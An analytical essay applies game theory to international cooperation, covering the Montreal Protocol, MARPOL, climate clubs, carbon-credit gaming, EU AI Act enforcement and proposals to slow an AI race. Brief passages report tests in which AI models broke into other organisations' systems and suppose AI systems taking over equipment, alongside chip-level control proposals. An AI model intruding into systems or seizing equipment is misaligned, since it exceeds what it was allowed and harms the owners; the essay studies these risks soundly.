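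A threat changes behaviour only if others expect it to be carried out. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade with non-members was credible because a ban would have served the members' own interests. If members had kept trading with outsiders, production could have moved to countries without limits (known as leakage), and members would have lost business with little gain for the ozone layer. The arrangement was thus self-enforcing, meaning that each party found it in its interest to comply without outside compulsion, and members never had to impose the ban.

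The treaty also offered rewards. Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which compensates poorer countries for the cost of complying and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also had easier limits at first, though they eventually had to meet the same ones. Barrett warns that trade restrictions used to enforce an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war, so the fund probably made the treaty's threat of restrictions easier to accept.

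The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a much weaker penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one to cancel out the penalty, or fail to comply again. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its Kyoto target. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which lets the injured party punish the offender. After the organisation ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

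It is hard to say how much of Montreal's success the trade rule explains, because every country joined and nobody tried the treaty without the rule. Conditions were also unusually favourable to cooperation. Barrett notes that substitutes cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths they would prevent, and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that some influential states stood to gain even by acting alone. For those states, the game was closer to what Oye calls harmony than to a prisoner's dilemma. The trade rule probably mattered most for countries that would otherwise have gained little or lost by joining.

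### Equipment that inspectors can check

Penalties work only if violations are detected, and that depends on what the rule requires. International rules on oil tankers allow a good comparison because they included two approaches to the same pollution. After a delivery, crews would fill some of a tanker's empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others, then pump the oily mixture into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker, and a million tons or more a year for the whole fleet.

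MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits how much oil ships may discharge. Near coasts, the discharge must leave no visible trace on the water, and further out a ship may release no more than 60 litres per mile. A tanker's total discharge on any ballast voyage may not exceed one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, which by Mitchell's figures would cut an average tanker's discharge from 400 tons to less than 7. Enforcing the coastal and per-mile limits meant finding ships at sea by aircraft or naval patrol, and only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute breaches of the per-mile limit. But inspectors in oil-exporting ports could detect breaches of the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil.

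The same convention also requires large tankers built after 1982 to have separate tanks for ballast water and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Ships built earlier face weaker versions of the rule. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has this equipment, and the port's government can detain a ship that lacks it.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule, which required separate ballast tanks on tankers, than with the discharge limits. Compliance was higher even though the tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of waste oil could save $17,000 per voyage. The industry backed the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rule. Both rules covered the same countries over the same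 years, so a general change in attitudes or oil prices is unlikely to explain the difference.

Mitchell attributes the result to the equipment rule being more transparent, carrying strong and credible sanctions, using existing institutions to keep governments' costs down, and preventing violations instead of just deterring them. A captain can decide to dump oil on every voyage, whereas an owner decides only once whether to install separate tanks. Detention also imposes an immediate loss without a long court case. The $17,000 saving may have had little effect because it did not always go to the people making the decision. Oil companies liked the total limit partly because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil that belonged to the companies.

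The equipment rule became stronger as more countries joined, because a tanker without the equipment had fewer ports to use. Barrett and colleagues re-examined both treaties in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024) and reported that over 99 percent of the oil shipped by sea is now carried in line with MARPOL's specifications. They attribute this to a feedback in which each new member increases the pressure on countries still outside to join.

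Requiring equipment does little if crews bypass it. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that Greg Linsin, an American prosecutor, complained of an "epidemic" of violations in which ships' crews intentionally disabled pollution-prevention equipment. Crews can switch off a device much more easily than they can bypass tanks built into the hull.

### How high a tariff a climate club needs

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban covered the harmful substances themselves. Carbon dioxide is harder to control, because almost every product involves some emissions and cutting them costs much more. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus examined what a broader trade penalty could achieve.

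Cutting emissions resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with the whole world. Nordhaus calculates that if ten identical countries each looked after only themselves, they would set a carbon price (a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) at a tenth of the level that would be best for all of them together. Voluntary coalitions do little better. As a coalition grows, its members must raise their carbon price further above the level each would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting. With identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable, and ten countries divided into five pairs reach a fifth of the best price.

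In Nordhaus's club, each member guarantees a minimum carbon price at home, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. A tariff on the carbon content of each product would miss much of a country's pollution, which comes from producing things that are never traded, though such a tariff may seem fairer. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so duties on carbon content would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

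Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices:

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
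| **4 percent tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff gives the United States two reasons to join the club. If it stayed out, members' tariffs would cost it $15.6 billion a year. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on countries still outside, though that gain would shrink as those countries joined. If every other region belonged and the tariff were 2 percent, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion in trade but save it $8.2 billion on climate policy, so it would still be slightly better off joining.

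Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With one, the results depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | Tariffs of 3 percent or more achieve all the possible gains from cooperation |
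| $25 | 18 percent | Tariffs of 3 percent or more achieve all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36 percent | Tariffs of 5 percent or more achieve nearly all the possible gains |
| $100 | 72 percent | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent, and lower tariffs achieve very little |

With a target carbon price of $100 a ton, most countries would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions. Few then join, so few charge the tariff, and staying out costs even less. At medium tariff rates, the average global carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. A more ambitious demand can therefore achieve less if the penalty doesn't rise with it.

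Countries in the model want to punish outsiders because small tariffs benefit whoever charges them. For example, an extra American tariff of 1 percent on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 percent and lowers Chinese income by 0.018 percent. This holds only if China doesn't retaliate, and Nordhaus assumes that outsiders never do. He proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but countries outside the club would have little reason to agree. Barrett's earlier warning that a threat usually becomes less credible as it becomes more severe also applies here. Nordhaus describes the club as an idealised blueprint that will never exist in its pure form. The simulations are better evidence about the size of the penalty relative to the sacrifice than about what any particular tariff would do.

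### When payments reward the wrong thing

Rewards create their own problem if the recipient controls the quantity that earns the money. The Kyoto Protocol let factories earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. They could sell these credits to countries that wanted to emit more than their limits allowed. One eligible gas was HFC-23, a waste product of making a refrigerant. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, gives its warming effect as 12,000 times that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. At the 2008 price of over €20 a credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 was worth around €240,000.

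Destroying the gas costs far less than the credits it earns. Barrett cites an estimate that factories in developing countries could have eliminated these emissions for under €100 million, which would have saved €4.6 billion in credits. Some of these factories could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian plants that earned carbon credits for destroying the waste gases HFC-23 and SF6. They found that the plants produced much more waste gas once it could earn credits, without a matching rise in useful products, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful SF6 to 16.9 percent after crediting began. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, more than half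 of the 54 million that Yeo reports they generated. The plants destroyed the extra gas, so the damage came from the buyers, who could use the credits to emit more carbon dioxide themselves.

A fixed limit on credits would have removed the incentive to make extra waste. If a plant could earn credits on no more than 2 tonnes of waste for every 100 tonnes of useful product, raising the waste to 16.9 tonnes would have earned it nothing. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had already proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 in the Clean Development Mechanism, the parallel scheme for developing countries. Paying only the cost of destroying the gas, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund does for compliance costs, would also have reduced the potential profit.

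A good formula is not enough if its supervisors have no reason to defend it. Yeo reports that three of the four Russian projects began with safeguards that were later dropped, and that the fourth never had any. The Russian government approved the country's credits and had to cancel one of its national emission allowances for each credit it issued, which should have made it careful. But Soviet industry had collapsed, leaving Russia with far more allowances than it needed, so it lost nothing by approving worthless credits.

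In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined the wider scheme to which these plants belonged. About 95 percent of its credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances, and about three-quarters probably did not represent real extra cuts. They estimate that the scheme may have let global emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes. By contrast, Yeo reports that 97 percent of Germany's credits rated well. Kollmuss et al.'s recommendation for international oversight follows from this difference, because an outside body would not share the host country's indifference.

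Credits for HFC-23 did not fail everywhere. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* summarises a study of 12 projects in China and Mexico by Resources for the Future, a research organisation. Factories received some credits they had not earned, but they also made cuts that received no credit, and the two nearly balanced. The projects came under the Clean Development Mechanism, which had international supervision.

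### Fines, liability and insurance for AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce rules on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and other services, including by fining them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Union has delayed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

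Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3 percent, or about 11 days' turnover. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying, the expected fine is less than three days' turnover. Releasing a model a few weeks sooner could be worth more than that to a company in a close race. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer much more than a fine. Like Montreal's trade rule, this power applies wherever the company is based, so a careful European company need not fear that a careless American rival will escape it.

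The Commission has not yet fined any AI developer under these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of reporting by Bloomberg, says formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027.

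That case shows two difficulties with fines. First, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves, so a fine could lead other companies to stay quiet unless hiding an incident costs more than reporting one. The law allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests, but this helps only once the Commission knows what to ask about. Second, President Trump has accused the European Union of using its technology laws against American companies, so the Commission may expect a large fine to provoke retaliation. Companies that foresee this will expect smaller fines. Fines can also weaken moral reasons for taking care, an effect known as crowding out.

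Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that two US senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation that lasted a year would cost about $91 million. That is less than 0.5 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, though several violations at once would cost more. Governments can fine only some of the companies in a global race, and for the rest they have turned to other tools such as export controls on chips.

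Liability makes the company that causes harm pay an amount that depends on the harm rather than on its turnover. This is an advantage if regulators cannot tell in advance which practices are dangerous. In the basic game, liability makes restraint dominant if racing adds more than 1 to the damages a firm expects to pay. People can already sue AI companies under ordinary law, but the effect on the largest risks is doubtful. If racing gives a firm worth 20 a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 10. But the firm can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most 0.2, far less than the 1 it gains by racing.

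Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. If the firm had to buy cover for the full 1,000, a fair premium would be about 10. If safer development cut the chance of disaster to a tenth of a percent, the premium would fall to about 1, and the saving of 9 would easily outweigh the gain from racing. But the insurer must be able to tell careful firms from careless ones, because a firm saves nothing by being careful if both pay the same premium. The insurer must also have enough capital to pay for a catastrophe, or its limited wealth will create the same problem as the firm's. Companies can buy some cover voluntarily, but compulsory insurance against large-scale harm from advanced AI is still mainly a proposal.

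### A fee on cooperation between AI companies

Fines and compulsory insurance need a government, and no government has authority over every company in the race. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a charge that companies would pay voluntarily. A neutral matchmaker would help rival AI companies arrange to share computing power, data or research. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm that an activity does to others. Here, cooperation does harm by making both companies faster and leaving less time for safety research.

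Kapelko takes the underlying race from a 2025 model by Tan. The value of the prize grows over time, and the company that launches first pays the development cost but takes the larger share. Suppose the cost is 1, the runner-up gets 20 percent of the prize, a launch has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each company 10. Launching first is worth the risk only once the prize exceeds about 4.7. But once the prize exceeds about 2.1, being first is better than being second, because a disaster hurts both companies whichever company causes it. Between these values, each company would launch at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Kapelko, following Tan, calls this range the Suicide Region.

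In this example, the region disappears if safety research raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to about 97 percent. It also disappears if the runner-up's share rises from 20 to 40 percent, even with no improvement in safety. Tan suggests remedies that include sharing the winner's gains in this way and making the company that causes a disaster bear more of its cost. Kapelko objects that someone would have to enforce these remedies. The matchmaker would instead use money from the companies' own deals to try to make launches safer.

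Companies would use the matchmaker only if the fee was lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. The fee should equal the number of years by which the deal brings the launch forward, times the fall in the chance of a safe launch for each year lost, times the cost of a disaster. For example, a deal might add 5 percent, or $50 billion in total, to the value of two companies that are each worth $500 billion and growing by 50 percent a year. By Kapelko's approximation, this deal brings the launch forward by 0.2 years. If each lost year lowers the chance of a safe launch by 11 percentage points and a disaster costs $1,000 billion, the fee is $22 billion and the companies keep the other $28 billion.

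If a disaster costs $10,000 billion, however, the correct fee is $220 billion, and neither company will pay it. Joining stops being worthwhile once the cost of a disaster passes about $2,300 billion, and a bigger deal doesn't help, because the fee grows in proportion to the gain. Companies have the ample reason to take part that Kapelko expects only if the danger is moderate compared with their value. If the danger is greater, the matchmaker must either undercharge, which speeds up the race, or collect nothing.

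The proposal also depends on how the matchmaker spends the money. Some alignment research makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded research has this effect, the scheme fails no matter how many deals the matchmaker arranges. Even with perfectly chosen research, doubling the number of deals would shorten the time needed to close the Suicide Region by less than a third. The matchmaker would therefore have to start well before the companies approached the point of launching. The scheme is still purely theoretical, and Kapelko doesn't estimate what real companies would gain or pay.

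## Changing which technologies and options are available

A new technology can change what actors want to do without enforcement, whereas fines, tariffs and payments work only as long as someone keeps collecting or paying them. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of petroleum products, which made whale oil unnecessary. People could switch to kerosene lamps without caring about whales. But a substitute removes demand only in the uses it takes over. Whaling grew again in the twentieth century, when engine-driven ships made it easier and manufacturers wanted whale oil for margarine and soap.

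In the basic game, racing beats restraint by 1 whatever the rival does. Suppose a new testing tool speeds up careful development and so adds 1.5 to the payoff of any firm that shows restraint. Restraint now yields 4.5 if the rival restrains and 1.5 if it races, compared with 4 and 1 for racing, so restraint is dominant. The tool works as well as a fine of 1.5 on racing that no firm can escape, and it needs no inspectors. But it makes restraint dominant only if it adds over 1 more to the payoff of restraint than to the payoff of racing. If it also added 1 to the payoff of a firm that races, racing would again be ahead by 0.5.

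### Offence and defence

The best-known account of how technology shapes rivalry comes from the study of war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the dilemma that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables.

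Technology can change whether offence or defence has the advantage, which affects both arms races and crises. Suppose a state spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack, and its rival can restore its own security for $60 million. If each side keeps responding with 60% of the other's last increase, the next increases are $36 million and about $22 million, and the two sides' total extra spending never exceeds $250 million. If restoring security costs $120 million instead, each increase is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. In a crisis, an advantage for offence creates the temptation to strike first that Schelling wanted to remove.

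The other variable is whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming anyone, and it gets a warning when a neighbour starts to buy weapons suited to attack. The two variables produce four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises turn into wars | States still alarm each other, but can often all be fairly safe |
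| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

Jervis thinks most periods of history resemble the top right cell, because attacking is usually harder than defending and armies that can defend can usually also attack.

Rivals can move from one cell to another by choosing different nuclear weapons. No country could shield its cities from a nuclear attack, but Jervis treats deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence, because an attacker would be destroyed in turn. A land-based missile can hit the enemy's cities in retaliation or its missiles in a first strike, so each side's new missiles threaten the other. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and finding enemy submarines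 required other equipment. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Schelling's calculations had favoured larger arsenals, whereas this remedy changes the type of weapon. It has become less effective because submarine-launched missiles are now much more accurate.

A technology affects leaders' decisions only through what they believe about it. Before 1914, trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage, but European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected attackers to win. Jervis argues that if they had understood the technology, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted it would make war impossible. It did make attacking much harder, but it could not deter governments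 that didn't realise this.

After the First World War, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, so they worried less about German rearmament than they otherwise would have. Germany wanted to change its borders, so it looked for a way to avoid another stalemate and found one in fast armoured attacks. A strong defence may reassure peaceful states, but it also gives an aggressor a reason to invent a way to defeat it.

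A modest improvement in defence could leave states worse off if offence starts with a strong advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to keep the peace. As offence grows stronger, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere between the two extremes.

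### Developing the safer technology first

Differential technology development applies similar reasoning to technology in general. It means delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposed it as a principle for governments, companies and research funders.

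Sandberg describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous thing itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the harm it does. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, like the chemicals that replaced ozone-damaging ones. These technologies help only if people use them. Sandberg mentions a claim that the American military deliberately set the codes on some of its nuclear locks to all zeros.

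People work on changing the order of inventions partly because they doubt that bans will last. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives it some support. Bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people badly want a technology that they can develop cheaply and out of sight. Even if a dangerous technology will be invented anyway, it still matters whether protection against it is developed first.

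It may also be easier to find support for a safeguard than to get everyone to hold back, because a safeguard needs only one willing funder, while restraint requires persuading every laboratory. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If ten funders, also independently, each have a 70 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful safeguard, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

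Encryption that resists quantum computers is an example already in use. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects communications, so cryptographers have designed replacements that should resist it. The United States published its first standards for them in 2024, and organisations are now switching. They need to switch before such a computer exists, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decipher them later. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs 5 years to switch, it must start at least 25 years before anyone has such a computer. The switch also reduces governments' incentive to build a code-breaking quantum computer, because there are fewer codes it could break.

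Delay, the other half of the principle, can be worthwhile even if the dangerous technology is already in use. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes an extension of its model in which a harmful technology can become safe, but the rate at which this happens may fall as use expands because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. For example, if researchers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a remedy while use is limited, they will need five years on average. If widespread use cuts that chance to 10 percent, they will need ten.

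Changing which technologies are available requires some ability to predict which ones are dangerous. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves steadily along a known trend.

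### How subsidies made solar power cheap

Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Governments funded research and then subsidized purchases of solar panels. Germany, for instance, passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of new panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years.

These purchases mattered because solar panels become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Sandberg gives the usual estimate that the price of a solar module falls by 20 percent each time the total quantity ever shipped doubles. If a module costs five times too much to compete, an 80 percent price drop takes a little over seven doublings, or about a 150-fold increase in total shipments. A single manufacturer has little reason to sell at a loss for that long, because its rivals would benefit from much of what it learned. Subsidies gave manufacturers a market in the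 meantime.

German subsidies helped to lower the price of solar panels, and during the 2010s the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by more than 80 percent. In many places, a power company that cares only about costs now has good reason to build one. Abolishing solar subsidies today would not make panels expensive again, whereas abolishing a carbon tax would restore the old incentive to pollute. The German subsidies also helped to lower prices for power companies in India, without India having to agree to anything. Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, needs tariffs to influence countries outside it.

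The 20 percent figure does not show how much of the fall in costs was due to subsidies, because sales and prices affect each other and research outside the industry also contributed. Cheap solar power also does not automatically close coal plants, which can run at night. People who cared about the outcome still had to start the process. Sandberg suggests that the early motive was fear that fossil fuels would run out, and that pollution and climate change became strong motives later. He adds that recognising the importance of green technology has rarely been enough on its own to advance it.

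### Defensive acceleration

Differential technology development leaves open who should control the protective technology. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, favours accelerating technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He argues that if attacking is easy, the likely result is a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in charge permanently. A central authority can also be the source of the danger. He is sceptical of a general slowdown because whoever cheats most would get ahead.

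One of his examples already in use is Community Notes, a feature on the social network X. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Someone who posts a falsehood therefore risks having a correction shown beneath it, without a moderator having to decide what is true. X still owns the system and could change or remove it, so the voting only partly disperses power over it.

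Project Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, is defensive but not decentralised, since one company chose who got access first. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. If they succeed, attackers who get such a model later will have less to gain from it. But users are protected only once someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Anthropic notes that the software industry normally waits 90 days after discovering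 a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair is available, before publishing the details.

The objection Buterin takes most seriously comes from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build good defences, so someone must also slow down the dangerous technology. He would start with legal liability. Those liable would include the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

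If that were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that let it run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would serve every chip, so a government could not exempt its own military. This would remove options from the basic game. Without the signatures, neither firm could race while the other held back, so neither would have to fear being the only one to stop. But governments would first have to agree to put the component in the chips. Buterin also regards the idea as a stopgap, because he expects that what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

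### Dividing a much larger total

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could make far more of everything, so that one side's gain would no longer have to be the other's loss and conflict over resources would no longer look unavoidable. He first presented the argument in a 2018 talk and developed it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopian" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

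Drexler assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same amount. Suppose two parties start with equal shares, which each values at 0. If total resources grow 1,000-fold and the parties split them equally, each has 1,000 times its starting amount, worth ln 1000, or 6.91. A party that takes 90 percent has 1,800 times its starting amount, worth ln 1800, or 7.50, so raising its share from 50 to 90 percent adds only 0.59.

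Now suppose that a party which tries to take 90 percent and fails forfeits the whole gain and ends up where it started. If *q* is the chance of failure, the attempt is worth 7.50(1 − *q*), which is less than 6.91 when *q* is above about 8 percent. The same calculation for smaller amounts of growth gives:

| Growth in total resources | Value of an equal split | Value of a 90 percent share | A grab is not worthwhile if its chance of failure exceeds |
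|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | No limit below 100 percent |
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20 percent |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8 percent |

The gap between the two shares is 0.59 in every row, with or without growth. On this measure, growth leaves the larger share just as attractive but increases what a party could lose by fighting for it, so the argument depends on conflict putting the gains at risk. Drexler concedes in a note that a logarithm gives equal gaps, but thinks real people would care less about the larger share. Someone with $100,000 a year would want to move up to $200,000 far more than they would want to receive $200 million instead of $100 million. If governments feel the same way, the limit is below 8 percent.

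Growth also affects the other party's willingness to resist. After 50 percent growth, a party left with a tenth of the total has less than a third of what it started with, so it has a strong reason to fight. After 1,000-fold growth, the same tenth makes it 200 times richer, a gain of 5.30 in log utility. If it could lose the whole gain by fighting, it would do better to accept the tenth unless it had at least a 77 percent chance of winning an equal split. An aggressor who foresees this may expect little resistance and judge the chance of failure to be well under 8 percent.

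Drexler says that the parties must also face what is effectively a single decision about the whole expansion. If growth arrives in steps of 50 percent, reaching 1,000-fold takes about 17 steps, and at each step a party risks only that step's gain. The relevant limit is then 59 percent, so a grab looks attractive repeatedly.

The most serious objection is that some of what rivals want does not grow. Only one country can be the most powerful, however rich everyone becomes. Suppose a party cares as much about the ratio of its resources to its rival's as about the resources themselves. A 90 percent share is a ratio of nine to one, which adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the value of a successful grab. After 1,000-fold growth, the party would accept up to a 29 percent chance of failure. Drexler acknowledges that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He suggests that abundance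 can at least make competition for status less harmful, since everyone can have a high standard of living even if some are much richer than others.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Drexler's other argument is about security. *Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative payoffs for two great powers with advanced AI, each of which can cooperate on defence or try to dominate the other:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
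|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler thinks that informed states that trusted each other would choose to cooperate. He thinks the main reason states do not consider cooperating is that they believe stable defence is technically impossible. But the payoffs as given do not make cooperation self-enforcing, because if B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating but 100 by dominating.

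A small risk of failure removes that reason. If a bid for domination fails with probability *q* and failure is worth −100, the bid is worth 100 − 200*q*, which is less than 95 when *q* exceeds 2.5 percent. It is hard to see how any government could be 97.5 percent sure of subduing a rival with nuclear weapons and advanced AI. The threshold depends on how much the winner values victory, and Drexler admits that a gap of 5 may undervalue the joys of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. If victory were worth 150, a bid would be worthwhile as long as its chance of failure was below 22 percent.

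Even when a bid for domination is too risky, each state has to worry about what the other will do. Suppose a bid against a cooperating rival fails 10 percent of the time, so it is worth 80. Suppose also that if both states bid, each faces an even gamble worth 0. If the other payoffs stay the same, the states are in a stag hunt, and A should cooperate only if it is at least 87 percent confident that B will. A needs this much confidence because a state that cooperates alone loses 100. If better defences raised that payoff to 0, cooperating would be at least as good as seeking domination, no matter how little A trusted B.

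Drexler expects ignorance, institutional habit and distrust to stand in the way, so he proposes that a state that sees the opportunity press one that does not to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which may not be believable if punishing would also hurt the state making the threat. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger to both sides if the arms race continues. Drexler does not expect states to change course soon, but *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* recommends that they plan now to do so when the risks become harder to ignore.

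The state under pressure may not see it that way, because it has to judge a plan that its rival designed, and a rival seeking dominance would also claim that the plan is good for both. Drexler suggests that if a state understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, the refusal is a sign of hostile intent and military preparations would be a natural response. But a government might refuse because it doubts the technology, and its rival's preparations would then confirm its fears.

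Stable defence may also be impossible, or dangerous to pursue. Jervis pointed out that a country that could protect its cities from nuclear retaliation could attack others without fear, which was one reason for the agreements to limit missile defences. A defence that one side completes first could therefore be as threatening as a new weapon. Drexler proposes that rivals avoid this by deploying their defences together. Under his proposal, defence would prevail because states built far more of it than of offence, and they would keep to that balance only if each could check what the others were building. He does not claim that defensive weapons will be inherently superior, and he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading.

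## Verification and deterrence between rivals

Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing may still race, either because each fears that the other won't hold back (a stag hunt) or because each would gain by cheating (a prisoner's dilemma). Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can help in both games. Good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, evidence helps only if a government can act on it soon enough to take away what the cheat hoped to gain.

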